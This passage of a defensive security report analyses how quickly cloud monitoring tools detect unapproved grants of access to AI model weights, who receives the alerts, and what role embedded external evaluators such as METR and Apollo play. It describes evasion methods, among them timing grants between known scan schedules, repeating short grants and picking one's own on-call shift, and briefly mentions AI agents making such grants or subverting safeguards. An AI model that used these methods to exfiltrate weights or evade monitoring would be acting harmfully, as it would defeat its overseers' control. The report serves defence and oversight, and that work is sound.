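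| Slow outbound connection | Network equipment or firewall | Raising the rate for one large transfer and leaving it |
| Access from one network only | Bucket policy | Deleting the condition that names the network |
| Review of security code | Code repository | Letting administrators merge without review |

None of these changes gives anyone access to the weights, so a tool that checks only for new read access will miss them all. They also have innocent explanations. A team moving a model to a new data centre has a good reason to ask for more bandwidth, and nobody benefits personally from reducing it afterwards. Anthropic's list of further work in May 2025 began with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", which implies that some existed.

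A company that relies on limits needs to declare them, review the declaration regularly and check the live settings against it, as it does for permissions. The advantage is that the list of limits is short and should rarely change. An insider also has to defeat several limits, ideally managed by different people, before the first change triggers an alert. A hardware cap on bandwidth is safer still, because nobody can raise it by calling the cloud provider.

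### Two attacks on Azure

An attack on a Microsoft Azure customer in early June 2026 gives some idea of what happens when permissions are the main defence. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026), Microsoft's account of the case, attributes the attack to an AI-driven group of that name, which other researchers call JADEPUFFER. The intruder used two stolen service principals, which are Azure's identities for programs. *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (The Hacker News, 2026) sets out the sequence that Microsoft reconstructed.

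The intrusion lasted about 18 hours. For nearly 16 of them, the intruder used one identity to explore the environment with more than 300 read operations. The intruder then used the other to carry out over 150 operations in 35 minutes to destroy resources or collect credentials. The destruction took about seven minutes and included more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, which hold data in Azure. The intruder also targeted databases, virtual machines and the locks that protect resources from deletion.

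LaPorte (2026) concludes in *Your Cloud Permissions Worked Exactly as Designed. That Was the Problem* that narrow permissions limit what a stolen identity can reach, but only independent safeguards can stop it from destroying what it reaches. Azure's delete locks are meant to be such a safeguard. Microsoft says a lock restricts all users and roles, regardless of their permissions.

The evidence on whether safeguards held is mixed. The intruder deleted most of the targeted storage accounts. Each of those must have had no working lock at the time, either because the customer had never set one or because the intruder had removed it. The databases survived only because the intruder's requests used a version of Azure's interface that didn't support them. Locks may have saved some of the remaining storage accounts, but those accounts could also have survived because of a mistake by the intruder,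 as the databases did.

A lock also gives little protection against an identity that can remove it. Tenable's *Ensure Azure Resource Manager Delete locks are applied to Azure Storage Accounts* explains that a user with the appropriate permissions has to remove the lock before anyone can delete the account. Azure's standard Contributor role can delete a storage account but can't remove a lock, so the lock is a second barrier against a stolen Contributor identity. The Owner role can do both, so for an Owner the lock adds only one more command. Likewise, an AWS ceiling adds only an extra step for an administrator who controls both the weights account and the management account.

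Delete locks would not have protected weights from theft, because people can still use a locked storage account. Theft can also be harder to establish afterwards than destruction, because a storage account looks the same after someone copies its data. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details AI-Enabled Cyberattacks on Cloud Systems and Email* (2026) reports that Microsoft could not verify whether the intruder had extracted any data.

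Another Azure intrusion more closely resembles an out-of-band grant. Microsoft (2026) attributes it to a group it calls Storm-2949, which took over employees' accounts. NHIMG, a group that specialises in the security of program identities, says in its summary of Microsoft's findings that these accounts had privileged roles. Storm-2949 used the accounts to change who could access a Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and encryption keys, and read dozens of secrets in four minutes.

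In the same intrusion, the intruder also tried to add a credential to a service principal and to read Key Vault secrets through a virtual machine's identity. Both attempts failed because the intruder lacked the necessary permissions. The intruder succeeded at another step by using the right to change permissions. For model weights, the most valuable limit may be on that right, so that no single account can both grant access and use it.

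### Using the model without taking it

All these measures are designed to stop a thief who wants to take the weights elsewhere. Anthropic likewise warns that someone who steals the weights could run the model on outside infrastructure, without the company's monitoring and safeguards. But an insider may be able to get much of the same benefit by running the model where it already is.

Suppose the administrator leaves the bucket alone and gives a colleague's role permission to send requests to an internal copy of the model that has no safety filters. The weights stay in their enclave, and the bandwidth limit has no practical effect because only text comes out. A limit strict enough to make stealing a one-terabyte model take ten years would still let through about 270 megabytes a day, or tens of thousands of pages. The colleague could use the model to plan a cyberattack or collect its answers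 to train an imitation. Thiergart and colleagues list model outputs among the assets to protect, partly because they can be used to train imitations.

This kind of misuse may become more attractive. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of the best models to come increasingly from research that AI companies run internally, rather than from sales to customers. An insider who could quietly direct some of that research would have little need to copy the weights and find computers to run them on.

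Some of the limits still help. If two people have to approve every new program that can use an unfiltered model, the administrator needs an accomplice. The SL5 draft's ban on unsigned code and interactive sessions would stop someone from retraining the model inside an enclave on a whim. But hundreds of employees may have legitimate reasons to send requests to a model, and a company can't require a second signature on each request. If a grant lets one more role send them, someone has to notice that the role is new and ask who approved it.

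## How fast an out-of-band grant to model weights would surface

Someone who gains access to the weights can start copying them at once, so a company needs to know how long a new grant could go unnoticed. Suppose again that an administrator adds `dashboard` to the weights bucket's policy at 2:10 a.m. The detection time is the interval from that moment until a person able to act learns of the grant. It is the sum of four delays:

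detection time = recording + evaluation + delivery + human response

- Recording lasts until the company's monitoring software has a record of the change.
- Evaluation lasts until the software has checked that record and raised an alert, including any wait for a scheduled check to start.
- Delivery lasts until the alert reaches someone's phone or work queue.
- Human response lasts until a person who can remove the grant has read the alert and understood it.

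The average detection time is the sum of the four average delays, but 99th percentiles can't be added the same way. If each delay stays within its own limit 99% of the time, the total could still exceed the sum of the four limits up to 4% of the time. A company therefore has to time the whole path to get a reliable figure.

Security software often measures only part of the time an out-of-band grant takes to surface. Wachdorf and Champlin (2026), in *Measuring and Tracking Detection Latency to Uplevel SecOps*, describe how customers of Google's security-monitoring product can subtract the time of an event from the time the software created a detection. The result includes the time taken to record and evaluate the event, but not the time before somebody reads the alert.

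Their formula also starts from the newest event involved in the detection. Suppose a rule requires both a new grant and a large download. If the grant came at 2:10, the download at 4:10 and the detection at 4:15, the formula gives a delay of five minutes, although the grant had been in place for more than two hours. The product also stores the time of the oldest event, which is the better starting point for a grant.

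### Scheduled scans and short grants

Tools that scan settings at intervals can't find a grant until the next scan. If scans run every P hours and an administrator makes the grant at a time unrelated to the schedule, the wait is equally likely to be any length from zero to P, and averages P/2. A daily scan therefore finds a lasting grant after 12 hours on average and 24 at most.

If the administrator removes the grant after d hours, where d is less than the scan interval P, the scan finds the grant only if it runs within those d hours. The chance of that is d/P, or about 2% (0.5/24) for a half-hour grant and a daily scan.

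Repeating a short grant raises the chance of detection only slowly. If an administrator made ten separate half-hour grants at unrelated times, a daily scan would have about a 19% chance of finding at least one. Detection would become more likely than not at the 33rd grant.

These figures are too optimistic if the administrator knows the schedule. Scans can't catch a grant that the administrator makes just after one scan and removes before the next. Schedules are often easy to look up. For example, HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, shows when each workspace's next drift check is due.

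Scanning at unpredictable times removes this advantage. If scans come once a day on average but are equally likely at every moment, a half-hour grant has about a 2% chance of detection whenever the administrator makes it. However, the average wait to detect a lasting grant doubles to 24 hours, because the gaps between scans vary and a grant is more likely to fall in a long one. A company could avoid this longer wait by keeping its fixed daily scan and adding a few random ones.

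### Audit logs and event streams

An audit log keeps the entries for both a grant and its removal. A rule that reads the log once an hour will therefore find even a grant that lasted only a minute, though it may find it an hour late.

CloudTrail writes files to a storage bucket about every five minutes. According to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, an entry typically arrives within an average of about five minutes of the call, but this isn't guaranteed. In *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, Cox (2023) measured the delay using a week of data from the AWS accounts of Tracebit, which sells decoys for catching intruders. Cox compared the time recorded in each entry with when its file was last modified. The average delay was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of entries arrived within slightly more than five. Fewer than 1 in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours,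 and Cox found nothing about the late entries that explained the delay.

A grant would probably take longer than average to appear in the logs of an account that holds only the weights. In Tracebit's busiest region, CloudTrail entries took 2 minutes 44 seconds on average to arrive, but in a region with very little activity nearly all of them took five minutes. Cox attributes this to a five-minute timer that starts with the first call. When the timer runs out, CloudTrail delivers all the entries collected so far as one batch. A grant in a quiet account starts the timer itself, so it waits longer than one in a busy account, which usually joins a batch already partly through its five minutes.

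Isolating the weights in their own account still makes sense because every permission change there stands out. Cox wonders whether making a harmless call every 30 seconds would shorten the delay in quiet regions. If the timer explanation is right, these calls would cut the average delay roughly in half but leave the usual maximum at about five minutes.

AWS can also send each call to EventBridge, a service that passes events to other software as they arrive. AWS says that calls that change settings reach EventBridge rules by default once a company has turned on a CloudTrail trail, but it gives no typical delay. EventBridge is probably faster because it avoids the wait for a log file, but it may be less complete. AWS (2026) says some services send events on a "best effort" basis, so in rare cases an event might not arrive. A company can run the same rule on both, using EventBridge for speed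 and the log files to catch any events it misses.

Other clouds have similar delays. Microsoft says Azure's activity logs, which record administrative changes, become available for alerts in 3 to 20 minutes. According to Google Cloud's *When to expect findings in Security Command Center*, its log-based detectors generally produce a finding less than 15 minutes after a log entry is written. Google's figure includes the time detectors take to evaluate the entry, so it isn't directly comparable with Microsoft's.

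A logging outage can make any of these figures wrong for a day. In January 2021, Microsoft took 22 and a half hours to fix a fault that delayed Azure's activity logs and the alerts based on them for some customers, according to Singleton (2021). A grant made that day could have gone unreported until the next day. Monitoring software should raise an alert when log entries stop arriving, and making a harmless API call at regular intervals makes such a gap easier to notice.

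Running detection rules on the logs adds more time. Some of Elastic's rules run every five minutes, while Google's product offers rules that run in near real time (about every ten minutes), hourly or daily. In a support article by Panther (2024), which sells log-monitoring software, a customer reports about 15 minutes between an event and its alert. CloudTrail's usual five-minute delay would account for only a third of that.

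The log entry for the grant to `dashboard` would arrive at an estimated 2:15, and a rule that runs every five minutes would probably find it by 2:20. If an administrator planned to remove the grant at 2:40, it would still be in place when the alert went out.

### Recorders and posture scanners

AWS Config records each resource's settings either continuously or once a day. AWS says that with continuous recording, notifications of a change arrive within minutes, though recording is best-effort and can take longer. One user of AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, reported that Config took two days to show some cluster deletions that CloudTrail had recorded. The person who replied could not reproduce the delay, so that user's settings may have caused it.

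Continuous recording can also miss a very short grant. AWS says that if a resource changes several times within a few minutes, Config records only the final settings. If an administrator added `dashboard` to the bucket's policy and removed it two minutes later, the Config history might show no change to the policy.

Daily recording is much more likely to miss a short-lived grant. According to AWS's *Recording Frequency*, Config in this mode stores only a resource's most recent state in each 24-hour period, and only if it differs from the previous one. The half-hour grant therefore has a 2% chance of being recorded. In a comparison AWS ran in an environment with many short-lived resources, continuous recording produced two records a day for encryption keys, while daily recording produced none.

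Daily recording wouldn't save money on the weights bucket, though cost is the usual reason for choosing it. AWS gives prices of $0.003 for a continuous record and $0.012 for a daily one, so daily recording is cheaper only when a resource changes more than four times a day. A bucket policy that changes once a month costs four times as much to record daily as continuously.

Running a rule more often doesn't make up for infrequent recording. If Config records settings daily, a rule that runs every eight hours will check the same recorded settings three times. AWS advises customers to match the two frequencies.

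AWS's posture scanner, Security Hub CSPM, depends on Config for many of its checks. According to AWS's *Schedule for running security checks*, some checks run when a resource changes and others run on a 12- or 24-hour schedule that customers can't change. Neither kind would find the grant to `dashboard` without a rule specific to this bucket.

Even with such a rule, a repeated grant could stay hidden. In an AWS example, a team fixes a failed periodic check, and Security Hub marks the finding as resolved. If someone undoes the fix before the next check, the scanner finds the same failure as last time and leaves the finding marked as resolved. On the weights bucket, an administrator could restore a grant that a colleague had just removed, and the finding would stay marked as resolved.

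AWS's access analysis takes longer to report access by a company's own users and roles than access from outside the company's zone of trust. AWS says a finding about outside access can take up to 30 minutes after a policy change. The tool rescans internal access every 24 hours.

The 30-minute figure also has exceptions. In rare cases the tool isn't notified of a policy change and finds it in the next periodic scan, within 24 hours. AWS says that changes to resource control policies don't trigger a rescan either. A company that relies on one of these policies to limit who can read the weights should watch the log for changes to the policy instead of waiting for this tool.

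Google Cloud's attack path simulations, which look for routes an intruder could take to valuable resources, run about every six hours, or less often in large organisations. At the six-hour interval, a grant that lasted half an hour would have about an 8% chance of being in place during a simulation.

### Terraform and Argo CD

HCP Terraform can run scheduled drift checks, which HashiCorp calls health assessments. HashiCorp's *Health* uses a 24-hour interval as an example but doesn't state a standard one. An older edition gave an interval of about four hours. A grant that lasts half an hour has about a 2% chance of being detected if checks run every 24 hours, and about 12.5% if they run every four.

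The checks can also stop unintentionally. If an engineer starts a Terraform run during a check, the service cancels the check and waits for the next period, so HashiCorp warns that a workspace with frequent runs may get no checks. If the latest run ended in an error, the checks pause until a run succeeds, even if that takes a week. The company should set an alert for when the last completed check is too old.

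By default, Argo CD checks Git for changes to the declared state every 120 seconds plus a random delay of up to 60 seconds, so a new commit can wait up to three minutes. It uses a separate watch to detect changes to the live cluster. According to Argo CD's *Reconcile Optimization*, it refreshes an application whenever one of the application's resources changes, except for changes to fields it has been set to ignore. By default, it processes these changes in batches every tenth of a second, according to Argo CD's *High Availability*.

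This is the fastest detection of any tool here, but it covers only the cluster, not the weights bucket. If a company manages the bucket through AWS Controllers for Kubernetes (ACK), it relies on ACK to detect changes made directly in AWS. According to AWS's *ACK concepts*, ACK checks for these changes every ten hours, though detection "will typically occur much sooner". AWS gives no figure for how much sooner. With the ten-hour check alone, ACK would find a lasting grant after five hours on average and would have a 5% chance of catching a grant that lasted half an hour. A team could easily assume that Argo CD's three-minute setting also applies to the bucket, when ACK's interval is ten hours.

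### The delays side by side

The published figures include providers' typical figures, which describe normal service but aren't guaranteed; default settings, which a company may have changed; and measurements, which cover only the accounts where they were made. In the table, the administrator adds `dashboard` to the bucket's policy and removes it half an hour later. The last row assumes that managers review everyone's access once a quarter.

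| Route | Delay or interval | Kind of figure | Does it find the half-hour grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail files | About 5 minutes on average | Typical, not guaranteed | Yes, if a rule looks for it |
| CloudTrail files at Tracebit | About 2.5 minutes on average; over 16 hours at worst | Measurement by Cox, 2023 | Yes, if a rule looks for it |
| EventBridge | No published figure found in AWS's description | None | Yes, unless the event is lost |
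| AWS Config, continuous | Within minutes | Typical, best effort | Probably |
| AWS Config, daily | 24 hours | Optional setting | 2% chance |
| AWS access analysis, own staff | 24 hours | Fixed schedule | 2% chance |
| Security Hub, periodic checks | 12 or 24 hours | Fixed schedule | No, without a rule for this bucket |
| HCP Terraform drift check | 24 hours | HashiCorp's example | 2% chance |
| Argo CD, watch on the cluster | A fraction of a second | Default | No, the bucket is outside the cluster |
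| Argo CD, check for new commits | 2 to 3 minutes | Default | No, it reads Git |
| ACK | Up to 10 hours | Default | 5% chance or somewhat better |
| Quarterly access review | 90 days | Assumption | 0.02% chance |

The table covers only an edit to the bucket's policy. If the administrator instead gave `dashboard` access through a new role that Terraform doesn't track, the Terraform row would change to "no", while the access analysis would still have its 2% chance.

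A slow check can still be worth having, because even a quarterly review will eventually find forgotten permissions, provided the reviewer looks at effective permissions.

### How long copying takes

Whether 10 minutes or 24 hours is fast enough depends on how quickly a thief can copy the model. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the copying time:

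| Connection speed | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 2.7 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |

These times assume that the connection runs at full speed throughout, but real transfers are usually somewhat slower. A thief who could first compress the weights to a quarter of their size, for example by storing each number less precisely, would need only a quarter of the time. The company's own connection also doesn't limit the speed of a copy between AWS buckets.

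The next table shows how long a person has to read the alert and remove the grant before the copy is complete, which is the copying time minus each tool's delay. It assumes that copying starts as soon as the grant takes effect, that a scheduled scan ran just before the grant, and that an event stream has a one-minute delay. The log rows allow five minutes for AWS or 20 for Azure, plus five for a rule to run.

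| Detection route | Delay before the alert | 100 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s | 1 Gb/s | 10 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event stream | 1 minute | 1.7 minutes | 26 minutes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| CloudTrail files | 10 minutes | None | 17 minutes | 4.3 hours | 18.5 days |
| Azure activity log at its slowest | 25 minutes | None | 2 minutes | 4.0 hours | 18.5 days |
| ACK | 10 hours | None | None | None | 18.1 days |
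| Daily scan | 24 hours | None | None | None | 17.5 days |
| Quarterly review | 90 days | None | None | None | None |

At 100 gigabits per second, alerting a person is unlikely to help. Software that removed the grant after one minute would interrupt the copy, but more than a third of the model would already have been copied. A partial copy is worth much less than a complete one, because a model normally needs all its layers to run. Still, the administrator could copy the rest later, so the company would also have to remove the administrator's rights.

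At 10 gigabits per second, a person has 17 minutes to remove the grant if the alert comes from CloudTrail files. That might be enough for a security team with someone awake at 2:20 a.m., but an engineer who has to wake up, find a laptop and work out what `dashboard` is could easily take longer. Automatic removal is much safer. If it took one minute, it would stop the copy at about 4%.

At 1 gigabit per second, ordinary log monitoring leaves more than four hours to stop the copy. This is the slowest speed in the table at which the choice between a log and a daily scan decides the outcome. The copy that began at 2:10 would finish at about 6:37 a.m., so an on-call engineer could stop it, but a team that reads its alerts at nine would be too late. A daily scan would have only about a 19% chance of running during the copy. Splitting the copy into nine half-hour grants at unrelated times would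 lower that chance only slightly, to about 17%, because the chance depends mostly on the total time the access is in place.

With a 10-megabit limit, even a daily scan finds a grant left in place before the thief has copied 6% of the model. An administrator who knew when the scan ran could evade it by removing the grant a few minutes before each scan and restoring it afterwards, and would lose very little copying time. By the end, the log would contain about 19 grants and 19 removals, and a rule could catch any of them. A slow connection therefore needs log monitoring as well, though the monitoring no longer has to be fast.

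For a company that can't slow its connections, the best combination is probably an event stream with automatic removal, backed up by the log files. A company with a slow connection that nobody can bypass can let a person investigate before removing access.

### Measuring detection time with test grants

The providers' figures exclude the time a person takes to respond, which may well be the longest of the four delays. That time depends on whether anyone is on duty at night, how many false alarms the responders have had that week, and whether they have the rights to remove a grant. The figures also don't show which settings a particular AI company has chosen. With different settings, one company using AWS Config and Terraform could find the grant in ten minutes while another using the same tools took a day.

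A company can measure its own detection time by making harmless unapproved grants and timing the response. For the weights bucket, a test could work like this:

1. Create a role called `test-reader` that nobody can assume, and have an account-wide ceiling deny it access to the weights.
2. At a random time, add `test-reader` to the weights bucket's policy directly in AWS, without changing the repository.
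3. Note when the log entry arrives, when the software creates a detection, when the alert reaches the on-call engineer, and when the engineer identifies the grant.
4. Remove the grant after a fixed period if nobody has reacted.

The test should use the real bucket, since a grant on a dummy bucket would not trigger rules that name the real one. The ceiling makes this safe by preventing `test-reader` from reading anything, but a tool that calculates effective permissions should therefore ignore the role. To test such a tool, the company needs a second bucket with worthless files and the same monitoring, and a role that can read those files.

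The timestamps in step 3 separate the four delays, so the company can see which one to shorten. Most of these timestamps already exist. Cox's comparison of entry times with file times measures the recording delay on AWS. For Azure, Microsoft stores the times when a log record was generated, when the monitoring service received it, and when it became available for queries. Wachdorf and Champlin's fields cover the step from there to a detection. The alerting system should have the alert's delivery time, and the engineer's first response in that system can mark the end of the last delay.

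The company should vary the type of test grant as well as its timing. A fast alert for an edit to the bucket's policy doesn't show that the company would quickly detect a grant on the encryption key, a change to the trust policy of `weights-reader`, or a new member of the on-call group. Some test grants should last for days and others for only a few minutes, because the short ones reveal which tools can detect a grant only while it is in place. Several should be made at night, on weekends and on holidays, when an insider would be most likely to act.

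The results should include missed grants. Suppose the company runs ten tests, finds eight grants in 20 minutes each, and never finds the other two. Averaging only the successes gives 20 minutes, which is misleading because it leaves out the misses. The company should report that the median was 20 minutes and that two of the ten grants went undetected. For cleaner statistics, Wachdorf and Champlin recommend a feature that filters out detections the software made only when it reprocessed its data. The company should be cautious about this feature for the same reason. Late-arriving log entries are one cause of reprocessing, and a thief would benefit most from those delays.

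A small number of tests can reveal common failures but not rare ones. If a company runs 30 tests and detects every grant in time, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 tests with no failures. Even 300 tests would probably miss the delays of more than ten minutes that Cox found in fewer than 1 in 3,000 log entries, so the company should look for those in its ordinary log traffic. Microsoft suggests using percentiles to find general trends in log delays and the maximum to find short spikes.

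Tests can also do harm if on-call engineers start to assume that every strange grant is a test. The engineers should not know the schedule and should remove each grant as if it were real. Someone without administrative rights should list the planned tests before they begin and compare every alert with the list afterwards. Otherwise, an administrator caught granting access to `dashboard` could claim it was a test.

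An AI company could publish the results without revealing much about its defences. Outsiders would learn more from the median and slowest detection times and the share of grants missed than from a list of the company's tools, especially if it also published the shortest time in which someone could copy the weights. It might reasonably withhold the types of grant it missed until it had fixed the problem.

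## Who receives drift alerts

A fast alert about `dashboard` does little good if it goes to a channel nobody reads, or only to the administrator who made the grant. Most of the tools described so far let whoever sets them up choose the recipients, and that person is often one of the administrators the alerts are about.

### Where alerts go by default

AWS Config can send notifications through a message channel, which AWS calls a topic. The topic is optional, and a new one has no subscribers. If nobody adds a subscriber, Config will still mark the weights bucket as noncompliant on its dashboard, but nobody will receive an alert.

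Companies with many accounts can add Config's aggregator, which copies results from every account in the organisation into one place, where a central security team can read them without holding rights in each account. But the aggregator sends no alerts, so the team would discover the failed rule only the next time somebody opened the page. To find out sooner, the team has to arrange for the weights account to send its notifications to a topic the team controls.

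Argo CD also sends no notifications until a company connects a messaging service and defines triggers, the conditions that cause a message. Teams usually subscribe by adding a line to the application's own settings, so the people who deploy an application tend to choose who gets its alerts. Argo CD's catalogue of ready-made triggers covers events such as a failed sync, but not an application going out of sync, so a team that wants to know about manual edits has to write that trigger itself.

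HCP Terraform shows drift in the affected workspace and can also send a message by email or chat. These messages are off by default, and only people with admin rights over the workspace can turn them on. Those people can usually apply Terraform changes too.

Among posture scanners, AWS Security Hub sends every finding to EventBridge, which forwards it only if someone has written a rule to do so. Microsoft Defender for Cloud, by default, emails high-severity alerts to the owners of a subscription (roughly Azure's equivalent of an AWS account). This default is sensible when the attacker is an outsider, but an owner can grant any permission in the subscription, and an owner who is the attacker would receive the alerts too.

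| Tool | Who hears about drift without extra setup | Who usually chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Config | Nobody | Administrators of the account |
| Config aggregator | Nobody, though a central team can look | Administrators of each source account |
| Argo CD | Nobody | The application's team or Argo CD's administrators |
| HCP Terraform | Nobody | Administrators of the workspace |
| AWS Security Hub | Nobody | Administrators of the account that collects findings |
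| Microsoft Defender for Cloud | Subscription owners, for high-severity alerts | Subscription owners and security administrators |

### Three designs for the weights bucket

Suppose an administrator called Moreno gives `dashboard` access to the weights, and a rule raises an alert ten minutes later, at 2:20 a.m. The company could send the alert to the team that owns the bucket, a central security team, or someone outside the administrators' reporting line.

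The owning team has the most context. Its members know that `dashboard` draws charts of training runs and doesn't need to read the weights, and they know whether anything broke that night, so they could dismiss a harmless alert in a minute. But Moreno may be one of them. If five engineers take turns on call, a grant made at a random time has a one in five chance of falling on Moreno's shift, but Moreno can check the rota and time the grant to fall on that shift. Sending the alert to the whole team helps somewhat, but a colleague who reads it at nine, next to a note from Moreno about fixing the dashboard, will probably believe the note, because most drift does come from fixes like that.

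A central security team has more practice at investigating alerts and may have someone awake at 2:20. It can also see several accounts at once, so it could connect Moreno's grant with a large download elsewhere. But it probably doesn't know what `dashboard` is for. Removing the access first and then asking someone else on the owning team is better than asking the person named in the log. Some security engineers may also be privileged administrators themselves, because they hold emergency rights over the cloud. If the heads of security and infrastructure report to the same executive, that executive can tell both of them to drop the matter.

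An internal auditor, a compliance officer or a board committee is harder to pressure, because Moreno's managers don't set their pay or budget. This matters most when the person behind the grant is senior. But an auditor is unlikely to be awake at 2:20, may not be able to read a bucket policy, and normally has no cloud permissions. An alert that reaches only the auditor therefore doesn't end the detection time. The company could partly fix this by giving the auditor a button that runs one fixed program, which restores the bucket's declared policy and does nothing else.

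For most cloud resources, alerting the owning team is enough. For the weights, alerts should also go to the on-call security engineer and the auditor, which adds little work because unapproved changes should be rare. The engineer should get the alert first and be clearly responsible for removing the grant, since three recipients can easily each assume that another is dealing with it. The owning team explains the change. The auditor gets a copy at the same time as the engineer and checks the next day that someone other than Moreno accepted the explanation.

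### Separation of duties and independent assessment

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the SL5 draft supplements. Two of those controls are relevant to choosing who receives drift alerts.

AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify duties that different people should hold and to set permissions accordingly, so that abuse is harder to commit alone. In an example from NIST's guidance that closely fits drift alerts, the security staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. A company that accepts the defaults above can easily break this rule. If `cloud-admin` can edit both the bucket's policy and the list of people subscribed to Config's topic, Moreno holds both duties and could remove a recipient before making the grant.

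CA-7(1) requires independent assessors to monitor an organisation's controls on an ongoing basis. According to NIST's guidance, assessors should not have a conflicting interest, assess their own work, act as the organisation's management or employees, or become its advocates. A security team that wrote the detection rules would be assessing its own work if it also judged how effective they were. NIST lets each organisation decide how much independence it needs. In its guidance on a related control, CA-2(1), NIST accepts assessors from elsewhere in the same organisation, so an internal auditor could qualify.

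Neither control specifies who should be woken by an alert at 2:20. CA-7(1) concerns whether the controls work, and a company could meet it by having an auditor run the test grants described earlier and review the results. But the monitoring must be ongoing, which requires more than an annual visit, and AI companies have only recently begun to let outsiders attempt anything like it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

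Some people want at least one person watching for drift to come from outside the company. Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many AI risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Testing a finished model can't establish whether the company's monitors cover every deployment, or how its staff respond when a monitor flags something. The paper concludes that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. The same argument applies to permissions, because an outsider can't tell from the model who can copy its weights.

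On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic supplied the team's six members with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrow redactions.

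A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the assessors' work. Two of the assessors have also published their own terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week pilot starting in early December.

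| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Specific terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it | Needs OpenAI's formal attestation, or its own proof, to publish what employees tell it |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but also publishes findings |
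| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of whether models deceive or cheat | Can't publish results about internal-only models |

Under the redaction terms, OpenAI can't ask Apollo Research to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, according to Apollo's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined, and will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is the kind of recipient the third design calls for, though it will receive a report rather than an alert.

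None of the assessors' assignments at OpenAI includes receiving an alert when someone changes a permission. OpenAI offers assessors access to "monitoring systems", and METR will see monitoring records from the training run it examines, but these cover what models did, and the assessors review them afterwards. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz argues that the programme as a whole falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to embed evaluators with employee-level access.

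METR's position at Anthropic is less clear. Employee-like access might let its staff look up who can read the weights, or ask the security team for a list of recent alerts. But the role Anthropic announced for METR is to assess risks and publish the results, not to respond to alerts as they arrive. If Moreno made the grant at Anthropic, METR would most likely learn of it weeks later, and only if it asked about access or alerts.

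Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what information evaluators should have or how they should report. A company and an evaluator can therefore agree that the evaluator will receive permission alerts, but they don't have to.

### Which monitoring METR found weak

A METR finding about Anthropic's monitoring could be mistaken for evidence about drift alerts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded that the monitoring was probably weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its August report.

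The section METR reviewed is about misalignment, the danger that an AI model will act against its developer's intentions. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the appendix on monitoring for that section covers "internal usage monitoring", much of which is automated review after the event. The appendix puts the security of model weights under a separate heading, among measures that block actions. METR's finding is therefore almost certainly about how well Anthropic monitors its AI models at work, not about alerts on its administrators' permission changes. If an AI agent with cloud rights made the grant, however, a monitor of the agent's actions might flag it.

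The finding is still relevant to outside recipients. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, before METR had employee-like access, and that was enough to change their view of the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review and made no redactions. A reader with only the public version would have formed too favourable an impression, and there is no obvious reason to expect public descriptions of permission monitoring to be more reliable.

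### Whether outsiders are independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR as a whole to step aside, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. Gyges wrote this in September, a month before Anthropic announced the terms. METR's right to publish without a veto answers part of the criticism, but a team of six is still small, and the access still depends on Anthropic's consent.

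These objections are weaker when an evaluator is investigating a stolen copy of the weights than when it is judging whether a model is safe. Anthropic might prefer a favourable safety verdict, so an evaluator with friends at the company could feel pressure to give one. But Anthropic has good reason to want Moreno caught, and an evaluator who liked everyone there would want that too. The evaluator therefore only has to be independent of the administrators.

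Suppose instead that an executive tells Moreno to give a small group secret use of an unreleased model. Security, internal audit and the owning team may all ultimately report to that executive, and the company itself no longer wants the alert to reach anyone. An outside recipient adds most in this case, but Gyges's point about revocable access is also hardest to answer here, because a recipient whom the executive can dismiss that afternoon offers limited protection.

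### Why companies limit what outsiders see

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its compromise is deep access for evaluators, who can see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

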